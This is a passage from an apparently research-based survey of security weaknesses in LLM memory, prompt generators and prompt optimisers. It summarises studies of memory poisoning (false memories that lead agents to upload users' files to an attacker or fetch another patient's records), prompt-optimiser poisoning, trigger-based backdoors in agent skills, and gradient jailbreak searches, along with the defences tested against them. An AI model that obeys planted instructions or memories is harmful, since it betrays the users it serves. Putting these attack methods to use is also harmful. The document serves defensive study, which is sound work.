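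Training a model to prefer its system prompt could make prompt generators more dangerous. The training makes the model harder to manipulate through user messages and tool results, but more likely to obey an attacker's sentence that a generator has copied into the system prompt. This follows from the definition of the instruction hierarchy and is not an experimental result. Developers therefore have a reason to test the generator again whenever they improve the model.

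### How an outsider writes a memory

In 2024, soon after OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outsiders could write to it. His post *ChatGPT*, on the blog Embrace The Red, describes three routes. When a user referred to a Google Doc containing hidden instructions, ChatGPT saved false memories from the document and used them in a new conversation. Instructions in an uploaded image also worked. Web pages failed at first, and Rehberger got them to work only some of the time. He could create dozens of memories at once or delete all the existing ones.

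When Rehberger asked ChatGPT for its system prompt, the memories appeared at the end. This suggests that ChatGPT gave them a privileged position in 2024, although a model's description of its own prompt is not proof. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger found web pages harder to use for the attack than before and concluded that OpenAI had quietly added some protection for browsing, but he found none for images or connected documents.

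Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied the same weakness in newer models and measured how often a false memory leads to harm. In the attack, which they call sleeper memory poisoning, the attacker controls only something the user shows the assistant, such as a document or web page, and cannot see the model's weights, its system prompt, the stored memories or any later conversation.

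One language model drafts an attack text that can carry any false memory, a second explains why the text fails in particular cases, and the first then revises it. An optional step rewords the false memory to resemble questions the user is likely to ask later, because many systems retrieve memories by similarity.

In one example from *Hidden in Memory*, an attacker tries to plant a memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain outside address. For the attack to work, the assistant must write the memory, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it.

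#### Writing

Pulipaka and colleagues paired documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code, with 700 false memories. Five hundred were meant to change the assistant's answers, for example by inventing a favourite brand or a health condition. The other 200 were meant to change its actions, as the upload memory does. An attempt counted as a success only if another model judged that the stored text kept the attacker's meaning.

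They tested two ways of storing memories. In one, the assistant saves them itself. In the other, a separate model, the memory manager, reads the user's question and the assistant's reply and decides what to save. The table gives the share of false memories stored for five of the six models.

| Model | Answers, assistant saves | Answers, manager saves | Actions, assistant saves | Actions, manager saves |
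|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |

The manager never sees the document, so the attack must make the assistant repeat the false memory in its reply and then make the manager save it. Defenders of generators point to this extra obstacle. It lowered every rate in the table but did not completely stop the attack for any of the models.

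The share stored depended heavily on the manager. In a smaller test with 70 documents, it ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the manager used in the main experiments. Some managers often saved nothing in doubtful cases. Others paraphrased the text but kept the attacker's aim, so paraphrasing alone is not a protection.

#### Retrieval

To test the later stages, the researchers put false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions without the document. When a separate model chose which memories were relevant, it retrieved the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests and for fewer than 20% of unrelated ones.

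A simpler search that always returned the five memories most similar to the request was much less selective for memories about actions. It retrieved the false memory at least 98% of the time, even when the request was unrelated. Some assistants skip the search and load every memory into every conversation.

#### Use

Once a model had the false memory, it acted on it in 60% to 89% of related agent tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones, depending on the model. In our example, a related task is one where the user asks for an export, and the assistant uploads the file to the attacker's address or tries to. False memories about answers affected 42% to 85% of related conversations and at most 6% of unrelated ones.

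Pulipaka and colleagues think the attack works because the memory looks like useful background. The assistant can act on it and still appear to be doing what the user asked.

The experiments are strong evidence that false memories persist, but only weak evidence that they gain authority. The setup that loaded every memory put memories in the system prompt for conversations and in a file in the agent's workspace for agent tasks. The experiments did not compare the two positions, so they do not show that position in the system prompt causes the harm.

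### Why the stage rates are not attack success rates

The summary of *Hidden in Memory* highlights two results: GPT-5.5 wrote up to 99.8% of false memories, and the models acted on retrieved memories in 60% to 89% of evaluations. Neither is the success rate of the whole attack, which is a product:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

Three stages that each succeed 90% of the time give an overall rate of only 73%. The two highlighted results cannot be multiplied together, because the first concerns memories about answers and the second memories about actions. The researchers also measured use by planting memories directly, including some the model would never have written itself.

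They also report rates for all three stages on matching sets of cases. The table below shows these rates for one fixed attack, where the later request is related to the memory and a separate model chooses which memories to retrieve.

| Model and target | Written | Retrieved | Used | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answers | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5, answers | 100.0% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
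| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% |
| Kimi K2.6, answers | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4, actions | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5, actions | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, actions | 3.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, actions | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% |
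| Kimi K2.6, actions | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% |

The success rate for a single stage of an attack can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 60% of the memories about actions that the researchers planted for related tasks, but the whole attack succeeded only 3% of the time because the model rarely wrote such a memory. (The two 100% figures in its row come from only three cases.) Attacks using memories about answers were much more effective against the same model, with an overall success rate of 52%.

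When the later task was unrelated, the overall rate for GPT-5.5 and actions fell to 2%:

0.850 × 0.200 × 0.118 ≈ 0.02

Even these overall rates apply only when the user has given the assistant the attacker's document. If only one user in a hundred does so, the rate across all users is a hundred times lower.

Persistence helps the attacker because a memory written once can affect many requests. For GPT-5.5, a stored memory affected about 2.4% of unrelated tasks (0.200 × 0.118). If the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one harmful action across 20 of them would be 38%, though the 2.4% figure is based on only two successes.

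Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks on the public websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24, and Kimi K2.6 in 22. Choosing attacks that had already worked partly explains these high rates, but the results show that in 2026 a document could still write to ChatGPT's memory, as Rehberger had demonstrated two years earlier.

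### An attack that depends on exact wording

In *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sends the assistant one message and has no access to the memory store. The message has two parts. The first is full of words about a chosen subject, such as health, so that the system will retrieve the stored message whenever someone asks about that subject. The second is a short string, found by a white-box gradient search, that pushes the model towards a specific answer.

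The attacker does not know what text will surround the string, so Tian and colleagues optimised it across many artificial prompts of different lengths, placing it at different depths. The main tests used MemoryOS, a research memory system, with Qwen2.5 7B as the model. The system retrieved the message for 46.5% of related questions, and the model then gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. On MemGPT, another memory system, the overall rate was 18.1%.

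Three older attacks, including a plainly worded instruction, never produced the attacker's answer. The attack also weakened over time. In one subject area, the system retrieved the message for 61.2% of first questions but only 35.4% on average over the first 50.

The attack is harder to carry out than these rates suggest, because the attacker needs the weights of the model or a closely related one. A string optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed completely on the versions with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. Tian and colleagues then optimised one string on two small Qwen models together. It worked on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions, neither of which was used in the optimisation, in 36.8% and 64.2% of the cases where the system retrieved it. A string optimised on Qwen and Mistral never worked on Llama.

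InjecMEM targets systems that store the original text. A generator that summarises or rewrites the text would probably break the attack's optimised string, although Tian and colleagues suggest that an attacker who could predict the rewriting might adapt to it. Sleeper memory poisoning relies instead on a false preference whose meaning can survive a paraphrase. Rewriting is therefore likely to protect better against attacks that depend on exact wording than against plausible lies.

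In InjecMEM, the person who later asks about the subject can be someone other than the attacker. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) likewise describes one user's queries affecting other users, which is possible only if the users share a memory.

### Harm without an attacker

A memory can weaken a model's safety even when it is true and nobody intends harm. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) uses the term "intent legitimation" for cases where harmless facts about a user make a harmful request look innocent. In the paper's example, a persona named Audrey has a history of hiking. An assistant without memory refuses a harmful request, but one that retrieves her history treats it as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

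Their benchmark, PS-Bench, compares assistants with and without memory on the same harmful requests. The memories come from long, harmless dialogues in which invented people discuss their hobbies, work and plans. The requests come from five existing safety benchmarks and fall into eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and abuse. The researchers tested five memory systems with five models and gave the model three retrieved memories each time. The assistant without memory had the same prompt template but no information about the user. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful.

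| Model | No memory | Lowest rate with memory | Highest rate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.8% | 19.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.6% | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% | 30.9% |

The share of harmful answers rose in all 25 combinations. Guo and colleagues report increases of 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the rate without memory. In percentage points, the increases ranged from 3.7 for GPT-4o mini to 21.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

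The content of the memories seems to matter more than their quantity. In a second experiment, the added dialogues all shared a single theme, such as money worries, depression or loneliness, while the harmful requests stayed the same. Harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the theme, and stayed about the same or even decreased in the others. This makes it less likely that harmful answers increase simply because any extra text distracts the model from its safety training.

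The design of the memory system also matters. Mem0, which stores fairly abstract memories, had the smallest rise for four of the five models. Systems that retrieve detailed accounts of past events generally did worse. This is a reason for a prompt generator to keep less of what the user said, although the assistant would then know less about the user.

These results also suggest that a user could get forbidden answers by building up a harmless but false life story in memory that makes later requests look legitimate. A filter that searches memories for commands would miss the story because it contains none. But the user could also put the same story in an ordinary message, and PS-Bench does not test whether storing it works better. PS-Bench also uses older models than *Hidden in Memory* does, so current rates may differ.

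### Checking memories before they take effect

The simplest response is to ask the user before saving a memory. Rehberger recommended that applications show users what a risky action will do and let them decide whether to continue. If the application's code enforces this, a document can no longer change the memory unnoticed. However, people may approve a false memory that looks like an ordinary preference. Confirmation also does not prevent intent legitimation, where the memories are true.

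Developers can also record where each piece of text came from (its provenance) and refuse to store anything from an untrusted source. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a version of this by marking outside content as untrusted and telling the model not to form memories from it. For memories about answers, this cut the write rate to under 5% for four of the six models, but GPT-5.4's rate was still 69.6%, and it rose to 84.0% when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence.

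Another defence, a set of automatically improved instructions, cut the rate for Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but an adapted attack raised it to 64.6%. Both defences depend on the model obeying the prompt. Code that blocks untrusted sources would be stricter, but it would still need to identify who wrote the text.

#### When user and attacker write the same sentence

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) explains why provenance alone is not enough. Suppose an assistant has recorded that a user likes detailed technical explanations, and then reads that the user now wants short summaries without code. The same words could mean that the user has become a manager or wants short answers only in certain meetings, or they could be sarcasm or an attacker's addition to a shared document.

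An attacker's text may also arrive through the same channel as the user's own. The attacker can plant a claim in a document and wait for the user to paste it into the chat. The system then labels the claim as the user's.

Hossain and colleagues give a lower limit on the errors of any rule that considers only the channel and the time since the user last confirmed the old preference. Let F be the share of false updates the rule accepts and R the share of genuine updates it rejects. Then, against the best attacker their assumptions allow:

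F + R ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how much the observations available to the rule differ between genuine and false updates. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to the same set of observations, so it lies between 0 and 1. The rule accepts a share 1 − R of genuine updates and a share F of false ones. The difference between these shares, 1 − R − F, cannot exceed δ, so F + R is at least 1 − δ.

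If δ is 0.2, a rule that rejects only 10% of genuine updates must accept at least 70% of false ones. If the attacker imitates genuine updates perfectly, δ is 0 and the rule accepts false updates as often as genuine ones. A developer can still choose which error to make. Refusing every update, for example, blocks all the false ones but leaves the assistant with outdated information when the user changes.

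#### How CAPTURE decides

Hossain and colleagues' CAPTURE system uses the history of the user's preferences as additional evidence. A small language model first records what each new statement claims, where it applies, how long it is likely to last and where it came from. A second component then chooses one of six actions: keep the old preference, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, quarantine the new claim, or ask the user. The assistant cannot retrieve a quarantined claim, and the system deletes it after about 14 days unless further evidence supports it.

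The system also separates lasting preferences from temporary ones. Confidence in a preference decays as exp(−γt) multiplied by a learned factor, where t is the number of days since the last supporting evidence. The rate γ is 0.01 for lasting preferences and 0.5 for temporary ones. After nine days without new evidence, the decay term is about 0.91 for a lasting preference and 0.01 for a temporary one. Replacing a lasting preference takes repeated evidence, so one pasted sentence should not be enough.

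Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE with two 8-billion-parameter models on 480 artificial user histories. The table compares it with three alternatives. The supervised alternative learned from the same labelled examples as CAPTURE but had a simpler memory.

| Method | Genuine changes followed | Standard attacks | Adaptive attacks | Attacks by outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% | Not tested | 50.4% |
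| Accept only the user's channel | 74.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% | 26.3% |
| Supervised alternative | 82.1% | 15.9% | 27.9% | 22.5% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 24.7% | 18.3% |

The channel rule allowed 4.8% of attacks that came from an outside document, compared with 7.0% for CAPTURE. When the user had pasted the attacker's words into the chat, the rule allowed 43.6% of attacks, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE.

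CAPTURE lost most of its advantage against adaptive attackers, who used its published weights to choose the wording most likely to pass. Its overall rate more than doubled, and its rate for pasted text rose to 38.1%. The difference between CAPTURE (24.7%) and the channel rule (22.1%) is too small to show which is safer, but CAPTURE still followed more genuine changes. The supervised alternative achieved most of CAPTURE's improvement over the simpler rules, so much of that improvement came from the labelled training data.

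Unlike the other five actions, asking the user gives the system new information. Hossain and colleagues' analysis treats a question as worthwhile when the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the error rate without asking. CAPTURE asked in 7.8% of interactions, and about 79% of those questions were justified according to the benchmark's labels.

The researchers also replayed the histories of 40 real people with attacks added. In that test, the answers to CAPTURE's questions came from stored annotations and were always correct. Real users would sometimes answer carelessly, especially about a passage they had pasted themselves.

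CAPTURE also keeps its safety limit outside the memory. It generates several answers, scores each for risk with a separate classifier, and discards any above a fixed threshold that no memory can change. This addresses the concern about authority, at least for harmful content, and removing the limit roughly tripled the success rate of attacks on safety. The limit may not help against the memory about exported files, because uploading a file to an address the user supposedly chose can look harmless.

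## Whether one person's input can change the prompts others receive

Some services build one prompt or memory from material that many users supply and use it for all of them, so an attacker who can change it affects people they have never contacted. Where each user has a separate prompt and memory, a user who gets a harmful sentence into their own system prompt jailbreaks only their own assistant, which an ordinary message might have done anyway. A poisoned document can still reach other people's memories, but only if they show it to their assistants.

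In the notation used earlier, with a personal generator, user i receives the output M(G(uᵢ), x), which depends only on that user's material and message. With a pooled generator, every user receives M(G(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), x), so each person's material can affect everyone's answers.

Much of the disagreement about prompt generators comes from whether one person's input can change the prompts others receive. One argument is that a generator adds at most 1 − p, because text jailbreaks already work on a share p of harmful requests. This assumes that the attacker wants the answer for themselves. A jailbreak typed into the attacker's own chat can't change a stranger's answers, so for an attacker with that goal p is 0, and the argument no longer limits what the generator can add.

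### How a prompt optimiser works

A prompt optimiser improves a system prompt by trial and error. It starts with a simple prompt and a set of queries, which may come from customers. At each step, the main model answers a batch of queries and a metric, often another model, scores the answers. A language model then reads the queries, answers and scores, and writes a new system prompt intended to raise the scores. The main model uses the new prompt for the next batch.

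An attacker can tamper with the queries or the scores. A company may not notice bad queries, because privacy rules can prevent its staff from reading individual customers' messages. Bad scores are also hard to spot, because a score doesn't include the reason it was given.

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested both kinds of interference. They mainly used TextGrad, an optimiser in which a language model criticises the answers and revises the prompt to address the criticism. In one run they used Trace, which works from a structured record of how the system produced each answer. GPT-4.1 answered the queries and rewrote the prompt, which was initially "You are a helpful assistant."

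The researchers split HarmBench's 400 harmful requests into 100 for optimisation and 300 for testing. Each run had 50 steps of 10 queries, so each of the 100 requests came up about five times. The attacker had no access to the model's weights or the optimiser's code. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the test requests at the start and at the worst step. Because of rounding, some of the changes shown differ by a point from the difference between the two rates.

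| What the attacker does | Score the optimiser receives | Starting ASR | Highest ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends harmful queries | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% | −2 |
| Sends harmful queries | Helpfulness, from a second scoring model | 8% | 24% | +16 |
| Sends harmful queries | Correctness | 8% | 27% | +18 |
| Also replaces the score | Harmfulness | 7% | 54% | +48 |
| Also replaces the score (Trace) | Harmfulness | 8% | 53% | +45 |
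| Adds false feedback to queries | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% | +23 |
| Adds false feedback to queries | Correctness | 8% | 56% | +48 |
| Adds false feedback, with 10% of queries from HarmBench | Helpfulness | 8% | 18% | +10 |
| Adds false feedback, but the developer marks where each query ends | Helpfulness | 7% | 15% | +7 |

In the runs with a replaced score, the attacker must control the metric, for example by breaking into an outside scoring service. The optimiser still had instructions to improve helpfulness, but the scores it received measured harm.

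False feedback requires much less access. The attacker writes a made-up rating into the query itself, high for requests that tend to produce harmful answers and low for the rest. The optimiser reads the query alongside the genuine scores and can mistake the made-up rating for one of them. Under this attack, it wrote a system prompt that told the model to minimise refusals. The attacker needs to know roughly which requests produce harmful answers, and can find out by trying requests on the system.

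### Why the choice of score matters

An optimiser favours whatever wording earns higher scores. In an invented example, a refusal scores 0.6 for helpfulness and a harmful answer scores 0.4, so adding safety instructions can raise the score. If the refusal instead scores 0.3 for correctness and the harmful answer scores 0.6, discouraging refusals can raise the score.

In the run with harmful queries and a helpfulness score, Zhao and colleagues found that the optimiser rewrote the prompt to put safety first after the first batch. They suspect that the helpfulness score partly measures harmlessness. The two scores that separate these qualities more strictly both led to a higher attack success rate. A developer could therefore make a model less safe just by choosing to optimise for correctness, if enough of the queries are harmful.

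False feedback raised the result by 25 points under the helpfulness score (from −2 to +23) and by 30 points under the correctness score (from +18 to +48). The effects of the two weaknesses roughly add up, so fixing only one leaves a developer exposed to the other.

The defence in the last row encloses each query in tags to show the optimiser where the customer's text ends. It cut the increase from 23 points to 7 and returned the average helpfulness score to the level measured without an attack. The test did not include an attacker who knew about the tags. Spotlighting, an earlier defence that also relies on delimiters, failed in 99% of cases once Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack to it.

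### How much of the increase is real

Zhao and colleagues report the highest ASR at any step because a developer might stop optimising at any point. But the highest of many measurements tends to be too high. If the true ASR is 8%, the standard error on 300 test requests is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 300) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent measurements is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true value, so a prompt that never changed would seem to get 3.5 points worse. This probably overstates the error, because every step used the same test requests and the model always picked its most likely next token. The starting prompt was identical in all nine runs and scored either 7% or 8%.

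Errors of this size can't explain increases of 23 or 48 points, though they could account for up to half of the 7 points that remained with the tags. With harmful queries alone, even the highest ASR was below the starting value, so the model was safer after every one of the 50 steps.

The worst step may be unusual, which is a bigger problem. In the two runs with a replaced score, the score measured harm. It averaged 18% with TextGrad and 8% with Trace, while the highest ASRs were 54% and 53%. Trace's average equals its starting value, which suggests that most of its prompts were about as safe as the original and a few were much worse. The comparison is rough because the averages may come from the optimisation queries rather than the test requests.

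The harm to users therefore depends on which prompt the developer releases. If the attacker has replaced the score, a developer who picks the highest-scoring prompt will tend to pick the most harmful one. False feedback leaves the genuine scores available, and the average helpfulness score fell slightly, from 0.61 to 0.57, so choosing by score might avoid the worst prompts.

Most of the runs also used only harmful queries, unlike real traffic. The exception drew 90% of its queries from a mostly harmless dataset, and the ASR still rose by 10 points. But Zhao and colleagues compare this run with the one in which every query was harmful and the score measured helpfulness. In that run, the harmful queries had prompted the optimiser to add safety instructions. Mostly harmless queries are less likely to prompt such instructions, so the ASR might have risen without any false feedback. Only a run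 with the same mixture of queries and no attack could separate the effect of the feedback from that of the mixture.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

A developer could catch many of these prompts by running a safety test before release. A backdoor is harder to find because it is a hidden rule that takes effect only when a particular trigger appears, so test results look normal unless the test includes that trigger.

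*When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies SkillOpt, an optimiser that writes a set of instructions called a Skill and places it ahead of the model's other instructions. SkillOpt scores the model's answers against an answer key. The attacker adds a marker to some questions and changes the answers to those questions in the key, so that the model appears to fail them unless it gives the attacker's phrase. In the study, GPT-5.6 Luna both answered the questions and wrote the Skill.

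The attack succeeded in all three runs with 400 short-answer questions, 30% of which were poisoned. The final Skill produced the attacker's phrase on all 200 test questions with the marker and on none of the 200 without it. When the researchers deleted the rule in one run, the behaviour disappeared.

SkillOpt adopts a new Skill only if it scores higher on a separate set of questions, which the attacker had not touched. The poisoned rule still passed because SkillOpt accepts or rejects several edits together. In a follow-up test, the rule alone left the score at 17% and passed in 3 of 10 evaluations because the scores vary randomly. It passed every time when combined with a useful edit. Testing each edit separately might prevent this, but Koh and colleagues have not yet measured how well that works.

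The same attack failed in all 120 attempts on spreadsheet tasks. SkillOpt's instructions discourage edits that contain specific values, so the optimiser dropped the exact text and cell address that the attack needed. When the researchers relaxed that instruction, the optimiser proposed the exact rule in all three runs, but a limit on the number of edits removed it in two. In the third, the rule worked on 32 of 40 spreadsheets. This supports the earlier argument that rewriting can block an attack, but the protection was accidental and depended on one sentence in the optimiser's instructions.

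An attacker can also test poisoned input on a copy of the system before using it. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes BadEvolve, an attack on agents that write reusable skills from their past tasks. The attacker runs poisoned tasks on a copy of the agent and checks whether it writes a malicious rule into a skill, loads that skill later, follows the rule, and produces the intended result. A language model then revises the tasks to fix the stage that failed, and the attacker discards revisions that make the attack less effective.

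With 20 poisoned tasks, BadEvolve made the agent add the attacker's chosen behaviour in 79.6% of later tasks that contained the trigger, averaged over 12 combinations of agent design and dataset. A fixed, hand-designed attack averaged 37.6%, and an automated attack that used only the final outcome averaged 27.8%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about one point. In a smaller set of tests, the attack worked just as well when the attacker's copy used a different language model from the victim's.

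Making the agent give wrong answers was harder with some models. On one dataset, the trigger caused wrong answers to 80.0% of the questions that Kimi-K2.5 would otherwise have answered correctly, compared with 54.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Neither attack is well suited to an ordinary chat customer. The attacker must supply answer keys as well as questions, which contributors to a public dataset are more likely to do. The trigger must also appear in the victim's request. The victim is unlikely to type an unusual code by chance, so the attacker would have to place it in something the victim submits, such as a shared file.

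### Planting records in a shared memory

Users can also affect one another without an optimiser if an agent keeps everyone's past tasks in one memory and retrieves similar ones as examples. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes one such attack, called MINJA. The attacker only sends queries and reads the answers. The victim's requests contain a term the victim would use anyway, such as a patient number, with no added trigger.

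In one example, an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's prescriptions. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false explanation that A's records are now stored under B. The agent repeats this in its reasoning and looks up B, and the system stores the exchange. The attacker then asks again with less of the explanation each time. The agent keeps looking up B because it retrieves its own earlier reasoning as an example. Eventually the memory contains normal-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves those exchanges and may return B's prescriptions.

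The researchers tested a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries planted a malicious record, and 76.8% of the victims' later queries led the agent to produce the attacker's reasoning. This second rate ranged from 57.0% for patient numbers to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

These tests used very small memories. For each target, the question-answering agent received 10 queries from the attacker and 30 ordinary ones from other users, while each of the other agents received 15 and 50. The attacker also sent shortened versions of each of its queries. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the success rate for patient numbers fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It fell only slightly for medications (95.6% to 88.9%) and hardly at all for shopping. But the ordinary queries never mentioned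 the victim's term. In a real hospital, many genuine records about patient A would compete with the planted ones, which could make the attack much harder.

Detection was unreliable. A prompt written to catch this specific attack flagged 131 of 135 attack queries about patient numbers but none of the 135 sent to the shopping agent. A general detection prompt flagged 53 of the shopping attacks, but also 34 of 50 harmless medical queries.

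### Editing the shared prompt directly

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, assume far more access. Their attacker can edit an application's system prompt, for instance by exploiting a software flaw, compromising a third-party library or intercepting network traffic, or can publish an application whose prompt is malicious from the start. None of these methods goes through a prompt generator.

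The results show what an attacker could do after reaching the prompt. Direct instructions, such as one to raise every email's score in a spam filter, were highly effective on every model and task tested. They needed no jailbreak because they contained nothing that looked forbidden. Examples with faulty reasoning worked less consistently, and some models resisted them. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help users. In a number-comparison task, users could prevent the error only by spelling out the correct steps.

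Guo and Cai grade each attack as highly, partly or not effective instead of giving success rates, so their results are not directly comparable with the others. Their formal definition is also very broad. It covers any changed prompt that alters the answer to at least one message, which would include most of a developer's own improvements.

An optimiser that pools input from many users could give ordinary users some of the access that Guo and Cai assume. Guo and Cai's subtler instructions would also pass a test like HarmBench, which measures harmful answers and would not detect bias in a spam filter.

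### Keeping users separate

The most direct protection is isolation, which keeps anything one user supplies out of every other user's prompt. The generator then computes G(uᵢ) for each person, so an attacker's material affects only the attacker's account. MINJA fails without a shared memory. An attacker could still take over a victim's account, as *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* objects, but would have to break into each account separately, and someone who controls an account can already do a great deal of harm.

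Developers can enforce isolation between users in code. The MemLeak study, summarised in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), found that retrieval from a pooled store disclosed one user's entries to another. Any one of three measures could stop this: dividing the store, filtering by owner, or checking ownership before the model sees the results. The study concerned leaks, but the same boundary should also keep out records planted by other users. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, proposes a more general rule that writing to shared memory must never silently widen access to the information.

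Isolating users from one another does not protect them from bad material in their own data. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes experiments with two robots. When a single model call controlled both, instructions hidden in the first robot's observations also affected the second in 60% of trials in one experiment and 100% in another. Using a separate call for each robot prevented this, but each robot still followed instructions hidden in its own observations. The rates are imprecise because each condition had only five trials.

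Isolation also has to cover the data used to build the generator. A service that trained a hypernetwork on its customers' histories would let users affect each other, even if it kept their memories separate.

#### What isolation costs

An assistant that is isolated to one user cannot learn from other people's experience. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this disadvantage with ShareMem, a memory system that shares descriptions of how to do tasks but keeps each user's preferences private. The paper used four models to compare ShareMem with a version in which each user had only their own experience.

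Sharing raised the rate of correct steps in web navigation by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, from baselines of between 41% and 45%. It raised average success on tasks such as deliveries and travel by 1.25 to 2.46 points, and raised scores on a coding test by 0.16 to 2.91 points out of 100. The web test probably favours sharing, because it excluded the user's own past experience of the same site.

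Sharing preferences as well produced lower average scores than ShareMem with every model on both the service and coding tests. On the coding test, three of the four models did worse than with no sharing. Developers therefore have little reason to pool preferences, and the main loss from isolating users is the few points of accuracy that shared experience adds.

Whether slightly lower accuracy is acceptable depends on the application. A hospital might accept it to prevent one user from redirecting another's patient lookup, while a shopping site might not. Sharing only procedures does not remove the risk, because the malicious rules in BadEvolve are procedures. ShareMem tells its model to replace personal details with general descriptions, much like the instruction that blocked the spreadsheet attack on SkillOpt. Hu and colleagues measured how useful the shared experience was, but did not test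 whether this step would stop an attacker.

A company that does share a single prompt among users can have someone read it, which would be impractical with a separate prompt for each of a million users. The three poisoned Skills in the short-answer experiment by Koh and colleagues were between 629 and 1,562 words long, and each contained the attacker's phrase in plain text, so a reviewer would probably have noticed it. BadEvolve's rules for wrong answers would be harder to spot, because Lin and colleagues found that the agent wrote them as ordinary-looking steps in solving the task.

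## The case that soft prompts are easier to attack than text

A soft prompt is a list of vectors that usually match no words, so a reviewer can't read it the way they can read a poisoned text prompt. People who think using vectors makes soft prompts easier to attack give two reasons. First, an attacker can search for harmful vectors far more efficiently than for harmful text, because a vector can change by a tiny amount and a word can't. Second, developers train models to refuse requests written in words and build filters that read words, so most vectors are unlike anything these protections have handled.

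Soft prompts give an attacker more options than text does. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, point out that every text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, made of the embeddings of its tokens, but that most soft prompts have no equivalent text. An attacker who can choose any vectors can therefore do at least as well as one who can choose any text, by the same inequality used earlier for generators. The inequality doesn't show how much better the best vectors are, or whether anyone can find them.

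In real models, a soft prompt can produce more distinct outputs than a text prompt of the same length. Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA 7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions, and their search was not exhaustive.

### Searching for words and searching for vectors

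An attacker who has the model's weights can treat both attacks as optimisation problems. The attacker picks a harmful request x and a target y, which is usually an opening in which the model agrees to help. A loss function L measures how unlikely the model is to write that opening. The attacker then looks for k extra tokens, or k extra vectors, that make the loss as small as possible:

- text: minimise L(M(E(x), E(t₁), …, E(tₖ)), y), where each t is a token in the vocabulary
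- vectors: minimise L(M(E(x), e₁, …, eₖ), y), where each e is any list of d numbers

E looks up a token's embedding. The two problems differ only in what the attacker may choose, but this changes how the search works. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token additions, which is too many to try.

For vectors, the attacker can follow the gradient directly:

e ← e − α × sign(gradient)

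In each step, the attacker changes every number in every vector by the step size α, lowering a number if raising it would increase the loss and raising it otherwise.

An attacker who is limited to text has to swap whole tokens and can't adjust them slightly. The standard token search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to guess which swaps would reduce the loss. It then tests the candidates, keeps the best and repeats, often changing one position at a time. The gradient is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large change, so the guesses can be wrong. Nasr and colleagues call these attacks "brittle" because the attacks have to convert vectors back into tokens.

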